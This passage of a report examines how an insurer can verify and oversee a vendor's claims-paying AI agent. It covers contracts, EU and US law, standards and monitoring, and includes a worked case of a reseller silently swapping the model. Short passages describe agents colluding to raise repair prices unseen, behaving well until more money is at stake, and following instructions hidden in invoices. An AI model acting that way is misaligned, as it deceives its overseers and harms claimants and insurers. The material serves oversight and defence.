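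When a model version is retired, a vendor can give up pinning without meaning to. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI will shut down several dated GPT-5 versions on 10 December 2026, and asks whether the undated name for one of them will keep working. A vendor that switched to an undated name would keep its service running, but the model behind that name could later change even if the vendor's code didn't.

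Model makers also retire other parts of an agent. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down its stored prompts, its evaluation tools and Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents. A vendor that stored its system prompt with OpenAI had to move it into its own code, even if it had pinned the model. If it also ran its tests on OpenAI's evaluation tools, it had to replace those at the same time.

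Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to models they need for comparisons. The insurer has the same problem, because after retirement it can no longer run the March agent beside the current one. It should run both agents on the same claims before the retirement date and keep the answers.

The best compromise is probably to pin the model for a limited period and start testing its successor when it comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice. The vendor can still install security fixes for the harness and tools as urgent changes.

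### Terms for the contract

The insurer needs the vendor's cooperation for most of this, so the contract should require it. The periods below are examples.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days for a material change, and two working days to pass on a retirement notice from the model's maker |
| Emergency changes | The vendor may install a security fix first but must tell the insurer within four hours |
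| Logs | Signed records of tool calls and configuration hashes, which the vendor keeps for a year |
| Testing | A copy of the agent for tests, access to the model's endpoint through the vendor's account, and permission to plant cases without warning |
| Rollback | The vendor keeps the previous configuration ready for 60 days and can restore it within 24 hours |
| Cost | Whoever makes or chooses the change pays for the tests, except for security fixes, where the companies share the cost |

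If the model's maker gives the vendor 60 days' notice of a change of model, the vendor cannot reliably promise 90 days unless it has a second supplier. The term on emergencies also has to define an emergency, or the vendor could use it for any update that was running late.

A rollback may not fully restore the old agent. Its memory will still contain notes that the newer version wrote, so the vendor has to save a copy of the memory before each change and restore it during the rollback. Rolling back a security fix brings back the flaw it fixed, and the vendor can't roll back to a model that has been retired.

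Who pays for testing affects what each company does. If the insurer paid for every test, the vendor would have little reason to combine small updates. A vendor that paid for every test might delay a security fix or describe a material change as routine. When a model is retired, the vendor should pay, because it chose the model and can include the cost in its price.

The EU AI Act will require some of these terms for high-risk AI systems, the category with its strictest rules. Under Article 25(4), the company that makes such a system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, and Schnurr thinks these could make such agreements common practice (*Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act*). But this agreement is between the vendor and the model's maker, so the insurer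 still has to negotiate its own.

### When the law treats a changed system as new

The AI Act calls the company that builds an AI system its provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already in use or on the market is a "substantial modification" if both of these conditions hold:

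- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. Changes the provider planned do not count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by defining the first one broadly.

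It is still unclear how this applies to a new model. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that upgrades a recruitment tool by replacing its general-purpose model, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The Commission must issue guidelines on the subject (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), but the AI Office was still developing them in June 2026.

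A deployer becomes the provider, and takes on all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not motor claims, so the claims agent is probably not high-risk. But if the insurer adapted the agent to price health insurance, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system.

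These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt as long as their design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the provider must comply in full. This gives providers a reason to postpone useful updates to older systems.

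The Act also does little about undeclared changes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it treats an audit as informative until somebody declares a change. If the model's maker alters the weights without changing the name, the provider may not know there is anything to assess.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law has a more developed version of the planned change. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to include a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the specific changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol.

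The main difference is that in the United States, the regulator (the FDA) reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for seven of the eight areas of listed high-risk uses, so a company can plan changes without anyone outside it approving them. A relying party should therefore give a European provider's statement that a change was "planned" less weight than an FDA authorisation, and ask to see the plan.

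An approved plan can also fail to cover an update's effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to systems that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the makers of the other systems validated them on the old scores, so those systems may now work less well even though they haven't changed. The insurer could have the same problem if a fraud detector relied on how often the claims agent refers a claim.

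The insurer and the vendor could write a similar plan for the claims agent. It might let the vendor release a new version of the harness without waiting for approval if the vendor has run the 300 paired claims, found no more than two newly wrong payments and sent the insurer the signed results. Such a plan is less suitable for a new model, because nobody can list in advance which behaviours will change.

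### Responding to a failed check

The insurer should decide before anything goes wrong how it will respond and what would restore the agent's permission.

| What happens | Response | What restores permission |
|---|---|---|
| One unexpected result on the stored claims or an identity test | Closer review: assessors check 20 payments a day instead of 10, and the insurer repeats the test | The repeat passes |
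| A repeated mismatch, an unfamiliar configuration hash or missing evidence | Narrower access: the agent proposes payments, and an assessor approves each one | The agent passes the tests for the part that changed |
| Disclosure of a claimant's details, or strong evidence of an error rate above 2% | Suspension: the agent loses access to the insurer's systems | The insurer knows the cause, the agent passes the acceptance test, and a named manager approves its return |

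Staff on duty should be able to restrict the agent without asking the vendor, but its permission should be restored only on the basis of test results. Otherwise people who want the backlog cleared will be tempted to let the agent back in early.

Some odd results will be false alarms. Suspending the agent after every one would be simpler, but claimants would wait longer for their money. The restriction also has to match the fault. If the agent is sending confidential details to the wrong people, the insurer has to block its emails, because approving its payments by hand will not help.

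Under Article 44(3) of the AI Act, an outside body that has certified a high-risk system can similarly restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time.

### Reaching every organisation that relies on the agent

The insurer can stop payments almost immediately, because its payment system checks the agent's permission for each one. It should withdraw only as much permission as it needs to. It can cancel the permission to make payments, refuse one configuration hash, or refuse the agent's identity, which blocks every version.

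The insurer has no such control over other organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that a single organisation governs, systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can control every agent only in the first type. Suppose the vendor has 50 customers and the insurer does not know who most of them are. A garage's agent may still be acting on a repair price that the claims agent agreed yesterday.

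One solution is a status page for baseline records. The vendor, or preferably an independent tester, signs a short statement that a record is valid, restricted or withdrawn. Every relying party fetches this statement before it accepts the agent. If the statement expires after an hour, a relying party that enforces the expiry stops accepting a withdrawn agent within an hour, even if no warning reaches it. The signer should also send direct messages, which are faster but miss any organisation that is not on its contact list. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is an existing standard for sending security messages between organisations.

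A failed test at one customer should not automatically withdraw the agent everywhere. If 50 customers each ran a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one of them would get a false alarm in about 92% of months. The customer should publish what it tested and found. Until the tester has repeated the test, the other customers should decide for themselves how to respond.

Expiry dates also ensure that keys nobody remembers to cancel eventually stop working. According to its changelog, OpenAI (2026) has let customers' administrators set a maximum lifetime for new API keys since 10 September 2026. The insurer could set similar limits on the keys it gives to vendors.

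### An unannounced model change, from signal to decision

Suppose the insurer renewed the baseline record in June, and the vendor buys the model through a reseller. On Monday 7 September, a manager notices that payments over the past four weeks came to about $990,000 instead of the usual $900,000. Recent hailstorms could explain the rise. The assessors' daily checks have not raised an alarm, but they have covered only 280 payments in those four weeks, and it would take about 350 to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 5%.

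The monthly run of 200 stored claims is due the same day. Fourteen of them change between "refer" and "pay", although no more than four had changed in any earlier run. The insurer begins closer review and repeats the run on Tuesday. Thirteen claims change, including 12 of the previous 14. From Wednesday morning, an assessor approves every payment.

Meanwhile the vendor looks for the cause. The hashes of the prompt, tools and filters match the record. The vendor reruns the stored claims with a copy of the June memory and gets the same result, so new notes in the memory did not cause the change. On Wednesday it sends stored questions about obscure facts to the reseller's endpoint and to the model maker's. The maker's answers differ from the stored ones on 3% of questions, which is about the usual rate, but the reseller's differ on 31%. On Thursday the reseller admits that it switched the model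 name to a newer model on 10 August.

The vendor warns its other customers the same day. Because the baseline record identifies the model only by name, the tested agent and the changed one have the same configuration hash, and withdrawing permission for that hash would stop both. The warning therefore gives the reseller's endpoint and the date of the change.

Assessors recheck the roughly 1,000 claims that the agent handled between 10 August and 8 September. They find 50 wrong payments, about 40 more than the March error rate would produce. At an average of $900 each, the extra errors cost about $36,000. The hail probably accounts for most of the remaining $54,000 of the rise.

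The insurer could accept the newer model after a full acceptance test, or return to the old one, which the maker still sells. It chooses the old model because that is quicker, and the vendor starts buying it directly. Tested on 300 stored claims with its current memory, the restored agent gets seven wrong that it previously got right, and corrects none of its earlier errors. When the vendor removes the notes written since 10 August, the agent gets one claim newly wrong and one newly right. The vendor keeps a copy of those notes for the investigation and signs a new baseline record without them. On 28 September the insurer lets the agent pay claims of up to $500 again, and two weeks later it restores the $2,000 limit.

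The contract makes the vendor responsible for its suppliers' unannounced changes, so the vendor pays the $36,000 and the cost of the tests, and can try to recover the money from the reseller. The vendor also begins testing the newer model, since the maker will eventually retire the old one. The insurer starts running the stored claims every week, which would probably have caught this change on 17 August and limited the extra loss to about $11,000.

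## Which checks existing standards and laws provide

The insurer recovered its $36,000 because its contract made the vendor responsible for unannounced changes by the vendor's suppliers. A customer with less bargaining power might have to accept the vendor's usual terms and rely on the checks that standards and laws already provide. These checks vary widely, and a vendor can truthfully say its agent meets several standards even if none of them covers how the agent handles claims.

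### What ten standards and products cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a company can show where its software came from, and in-toto is a format for signed statements about software. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1, from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a certification standard for agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that companies install around their agents. Payment schemes such as Mastercard's Agent Pay let an agent buy things with a person's card.

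The table compares these with the main standards for identity, authorisation and attestation. A check is "required" if a system cannot conform without it, "optional" if the standard or product provides for it but lets users leave it out, and "absent" if the core documents do not provide for it.

| | Identity | Authorisation | Software and model integrity | Behaviour when tested | Behaviour over time | Evidence another organisation can check |
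|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| MCP | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| A2A | Optional | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Required | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| IETF remote attestation | Optional | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent | Required |
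| SLSA and in-toto | Absent | Absent | Required | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| AIUC-1 | Absent | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Payment schemes for agents | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |

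OpenID Connect requires an account's identity, but several agents may share an account. MCP makes authorisation optional, and the builder of an agent's software chooses the name and version it reports. A tool can be labelled as read-only, but the MCP specification warns against trusting the label unless the tool's server is trusted. A2A requires the receiving agent to check authorisation for every operation, but the operator sets the rules. An agent's A2A card may also require no authentication, so the agent can conform to A2A while accepting requests from anybody.

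Remote attestation is meant to report what software is running, but checking that software's integrity is optional because a valid Entity Attestation Token need not contain a hash. With SPIFFE, the vendor likewise decides which software checks to make before its agent gets a certificate.

SLSA requires a record that ties a software file's hash to the process that built it, and from Level 2 upwards the record must be signed. The record identifies the build system, not the agent that later makes a request. in-toto provides an optional check on behaviour through a type of statement for test results. The vendor could sign a statement that the harness with a particular hash passed the March tests, and the insurer's software could refuse any harness without such a statement. This would not work for a hosted model, because the vendor has no hash for it.

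ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for validating an AI system and for monitoring it in operation. These controls are in an annex, and an organisation may omit any of them if it justifies the omission in writing. A certificate shows that an auditor examined how the company manages AI, but not that anybody measured how often the claims agent wrongly pays a claim. If the vendor followed its own approval procedure when it shortened the prompt on 14 July, its certificate would remain valid.

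Payment schemes provide good evidence across organisations, but only on a narrow question. Reid and colleagues report that Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the user agreed to buy. Neither scheme shows whether the agent chose sensibly, and card networks' fraud checks cover payments, not how an agent reached its decision.

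### What an AIUC-1 certificate shows

AIUC-1 is the only entry in the table marked "required" in both columns on behaviour. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's service listing, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Auditors test the agent and review the company's controls once a year, and technical testing continues at least quarterly. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists deception, bias, high-risk advice and answers outside the agent's job among the things outside testers look for every three months. Reid and colleagues add that the standard requires the agent's chain of actions to be logged.

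An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular system or product and lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. The assessment includes access controls, according to Schellman, an accredited auditor. But the certificate doesn't give the agent a key to prove its identity, or the customer a hash of the weights. The insurer would still have to confirm that the agent making a request is the certified one.

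Quarterly tests are also infrequent for an agent that pays 1,000 claims a month. If a model changes at random between tests, the next test is about six weeks away on average. The change on 10 August caused about $36,000 of wrong payments in a month, so six weeks of them would have totalled about $54,000. Even then, the test would catch the problem only if it covered the right kind of error, because an agent can avoid deception and bias and still accept an inflated repair invoice.

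AIUC's independence is also in some doubt. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports the criticism that AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and has an interest in insuring the agents. An insurer has reason to want accurate tests, since it pays when agents fail, but it also benefits when more companies buy certificates. But BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls, and PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* credits the standard to a consortium of more than 100 security leaders from large companies.

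The certificate is most useful to the insurer if the vendor also supplies the test results behind it. The insurer should ask which configuration the testers used, how many cases they ran, when they last ran them and which optional controls the vendor adopted. It could then shorten its tests for hidden instructions and disclosure, but it would still need to test the agent on the insurer's own claims.

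### Whether frameworks check only who an agent is

Many people who write about agents argue that existing frameworks verify who an agent is but not what it does. Pico (2026), in *The State of Agent Identity*, calls the missing part "cross-organizational behavioral continuity". Pico is building AgentLair, a product meant to fill this gap. Gorlla makes a similar argument and works for a company that sells checks on behaviour. Both may be right, but they have a commercial reason to overlook products that already fill part of the gap.

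The claim is largely right about protocols, since the core documents of OAuth, MCP, A2A, SPIFFE and WIMSE include no check on behaviour. It is wrong about frameworks in general, because AIUC-1 requires such checks and several other frameworks offer them.

Microsoft's toolkit is a counterexample. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages, one of which gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* specifies that the score reflects the agent's past behaviour on five dimensions and falls over time unless the agent produces good results. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft, also covers behaviour monitoring. A company could use the score to narrow an agent's permissions automatically, much as the insurer does by hand when a test fails.

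The score is a rough measure, however. Under Microsoft's calibration guidance, an agent with a registered identifier and a verified sponsor starts at 600, and one without a sponsor starts at 450. An agent created by a trusted agent starts with 70% of its creator's score. If the creator has 900 points, the new agent starts at 630, higher than a new agent with a sponsor, although nobody has seen either of them work. Inactivity lowers a score, but not below the floor of the agent's tier. A trusted agent could therefore be inactive for months while its vendor replaced the model, and still have at least 500 points when it resumed work.

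The toolkit also misses some kinds of bad behaviour. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit controls actions one at a time, so an agent allowed to read a database and send messages could post the customer list in a public channel. The log records what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

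Other frameworks explicitly include behaviour, such as the Agentic Trust Framework, which has an element called "Behavior" with five requirements. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) counts the toolkit as meeting all five, though two only partially, and states that this is a self-assessment. Nguyen and Husain note that Microsoft has published detection rates for hidden instructions but no figures for how often attacks get past the toolkit's enforcement.

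The bigger weakness is that most of this evidence stays inside one organisation. If the vendor's toolkit gives the claims agent 850 points, the insurer has no established way to verify the number or learn what produced it. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still listed identity across organisations, policy across organisations and hardware attestation of stored keys as proposals. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), the proposal on policy, explains that when one company's agent calls another company's tool, both companies' rules apply, but there is no mechanism for evaluating them together. Nguyen and Husain also found no way for another organisation to see any checks the toolkit makes on an agent's model and tools.

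Smaller incompatibilities also cause problems. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit's Python and .NET versions begin an agent's identifier with "did:mesh", while its TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use "did:agentmesh". If the insurer wrote a rule for one prefix and the vendor's agent had the other, the rule would not apply to that agent. Microsoft plans to adopt a single prefix.

Some proposals would send evidence about an agent's behaviour from one organisation to another. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes sending a score for runtime behaviour alongside the agent's identity. In the *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, independent scanners sign their findings, and each relying party calculates its own level of trust from them. The NBTP approach is better than accepting the vendor's score because the insurer could decide which scanners to trust and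 how quickly their findings should expire. Both proposals are drafts from companies with products to promote, and neither is an adopted standard. A scanner would also need access to the claims agent and would have to test it on tasks similar to motor claims.

Reid and colleagues describe MIT's Project NANDA, which is assembling a registry of agents that several institutions would run. The registry would record signals such as accuracy and incident counts for each agent. Much of this information would come from other agents, which could give one another falsely favourable reports.

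Many frameworks check behaviour, but few let another organisation verify the result. AIUC-1 does, but its certificate summarises periodic tests of a product. The insurer needs recent evidence about the particular agent that is asking for money.

### One organisation, shared rules and open environments

How much evidence the insurer can get also depends on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in an interaction. In August 2026 they described the tiers as follows:

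- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It trusts them because it knows where they came from.
- Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform such as a marketplace. The shared framework provides the basis for trust.
- In open environments, no central authority exists. An organisation has to verify each claim about an unknown agent or do without trust.

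The tier depends on an organisation's choices about deployment, not on how advanced its technology is. It can also change without anyone deciding it should. The insurer may have designed its email system for human claimants, but if a claimant's own agent writes the emails, the claims agent is dealing with an agent the insurer doesn't govern. The insurer could therefore have singular governance over its internal fraud detector, federated governance with the garages in its network, and an open environment in its inbox.

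The feasible checks differ accordingly.

| Check | One organisation in charge | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The organisation's own access system, with a named owner for every agent | A shared identity system that any member can consult | Only for agents whose operators adopt a voluntary standard |
| Authorisation | A fresh check at each important action | The same, with agreed meanings for terms and time to cancel a deal | Strict limits on the organisation's own agent and systems |
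| Software and model | A full comparison with the baseline record, except for models on outside servers | Attestation, if the shared rules require it | Rarely possible |
| Behaviour when tested | Tests of all the agents together | Joint tests in a shared environment | Tests of the organisation's own agent against simulated attackers |
| Behaviour over time | Complete logs and monitoring | Shared incident reports and monitoring of the whole group | Monitoring of the organisation's own agent |
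| Evidence after a failure | Internal logs | A shared log in which each member signs its part | The organisation's own log, and whatever the other side chooses to provide |

A single organisation can carry out most of these checks without anyone's permission. The main limitation arises when a supplier hosts the model. The organisation also has to keep up with the volume of work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for human reviewers and planting known errors to see how many they catch. The insurer could do this with the assessors who approve payments during a restriction.

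Shared rules can compel other members to provide evidence. The insurer could require every garage to give its agent a verifiable identity, report incidents and take part in joint tests. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole group as well, because individual members cannot see some failures. For example, several garages' agents might learn to raise repair prices together without exchanging a message. Each garage's log would look normal, but the insurer could notice the pattern by comparing all their quotes. These arrangements depend on compatible technology, and if garages buy agents from different suppliers, the identity systems may not work together.

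In an open environment, even an agent's identity is hard to establish. The necessary formats exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials for agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer that helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult when nobody knows who relies on it. Short expiry dates help, but they work less well for agents that run for months.

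Reputation is a poor substitute when one person can create many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents each. An agent with 80 good reviews could have received all of them from its owner's other agents. Testing an unknown agent also has limited value, because the agent may behave well until more money is at stake.

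Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow job, or give it more freedom but connect it only to infrastructure that follows voluntary standards. For the claims agent, the narrow job is better. The agent can accept a claimant's invoice from any sender, as long as it checks the contents and never follows them as instructions, and the payment system applies its own limits.

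### What state laws ask of model makers

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

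New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies the same revenue threshold, requires published safety frameworks and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and has similar rules. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

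None of the three laws lets a customer confirm which agent it is running. The models' maker could have published a full transparency report on both models and complied with every duty, and the laws still would not have helped the customer confirm that the reseller had switched models in August. The laws did not apply to the reseller or the vendor because neither had trained a frontier model. The wrong payments were also far too small to count as a critical safety incident.

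The laws would help only slightly if the maker itself had changed the model. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but does not define the term, so a maker could reasonably decide that a small change needs no report. If it did publish a report, the insurer would learn that a new version existed, but the report need not contain a hash or show which version answers requests sent to a particular address. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but selling one model under another's name is a different matter. A customer who suspected substitution would have to rely on its contract or on general laws against fraud and misleading trade practices.

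The Illinois audits might eventually provide more, because an auditor inside the company could examine how it links model names to weights and whether it records every change. But an annual audit would describe the company's procedures, so the insurer would still need evidence about the requests its agent sent between audits.

### Which gaps need a standard, a contract, an auditor or a law

A technical standard could close the gaps caused by the lack of a common format. The insurer's payment system could check a configuration hash automatically if every vendor calculated it from the same fields and put it in the same part of a token. The package that Nguyen and Husain released shows that existing token formats can carry this information, and NIST's work on agent identity could help companies agree on a common format. A standard could also define how to report test results, including the number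 of cases, the date, the scoring rules and the hash of the configuration tested. The insurer would then know whether a vendor's 1% error rate meant 12 errors in 1,200 claims or one in 100.

But a format doesn't require anyone to fill it in. If the vendor won't reveal its prompt or allow planted test cases, the insurer needs a contract that requires it to. The contract should also set the terms that depend on the job, such as the 2% tolerance for wrong payments and who pays for a new test. A standard that set one error rate for every agent would be too strict for drafting emails and too loose for approving surgery.

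An auditor is useful when the evidence is confidential, like the vendor's prompt, or when the party supplying it has a reason to mislead. Auditors could also test an agent once for all the vendor's customers. This works only if they examine the version the customers use, publish enough detail and do not depend too heavily on the vendor for income.

A law is needed mainly when the organisation with the evidence has no reason to negotiate. A small vendor can't make a large model maker attest its servers or keep an old version available, and an insurer usually has no contract with the maker. A law could require model makers to disclose every material change to a model behind an existing name, which would also make the EU's rule on modified systems more effective. Lawmakers would have to define "material" carefully, or makers would either announce thousands of trivial changes or omit important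 ones.

A law could also protect people outside the contract. If the claims agent starts rejecting honest claims, the insurer may save money and have little reason to investigate. Claimants cannot inspect the agent, choose its auditor or negotiate its error rate, so they depend on insurance regulators and the courts.
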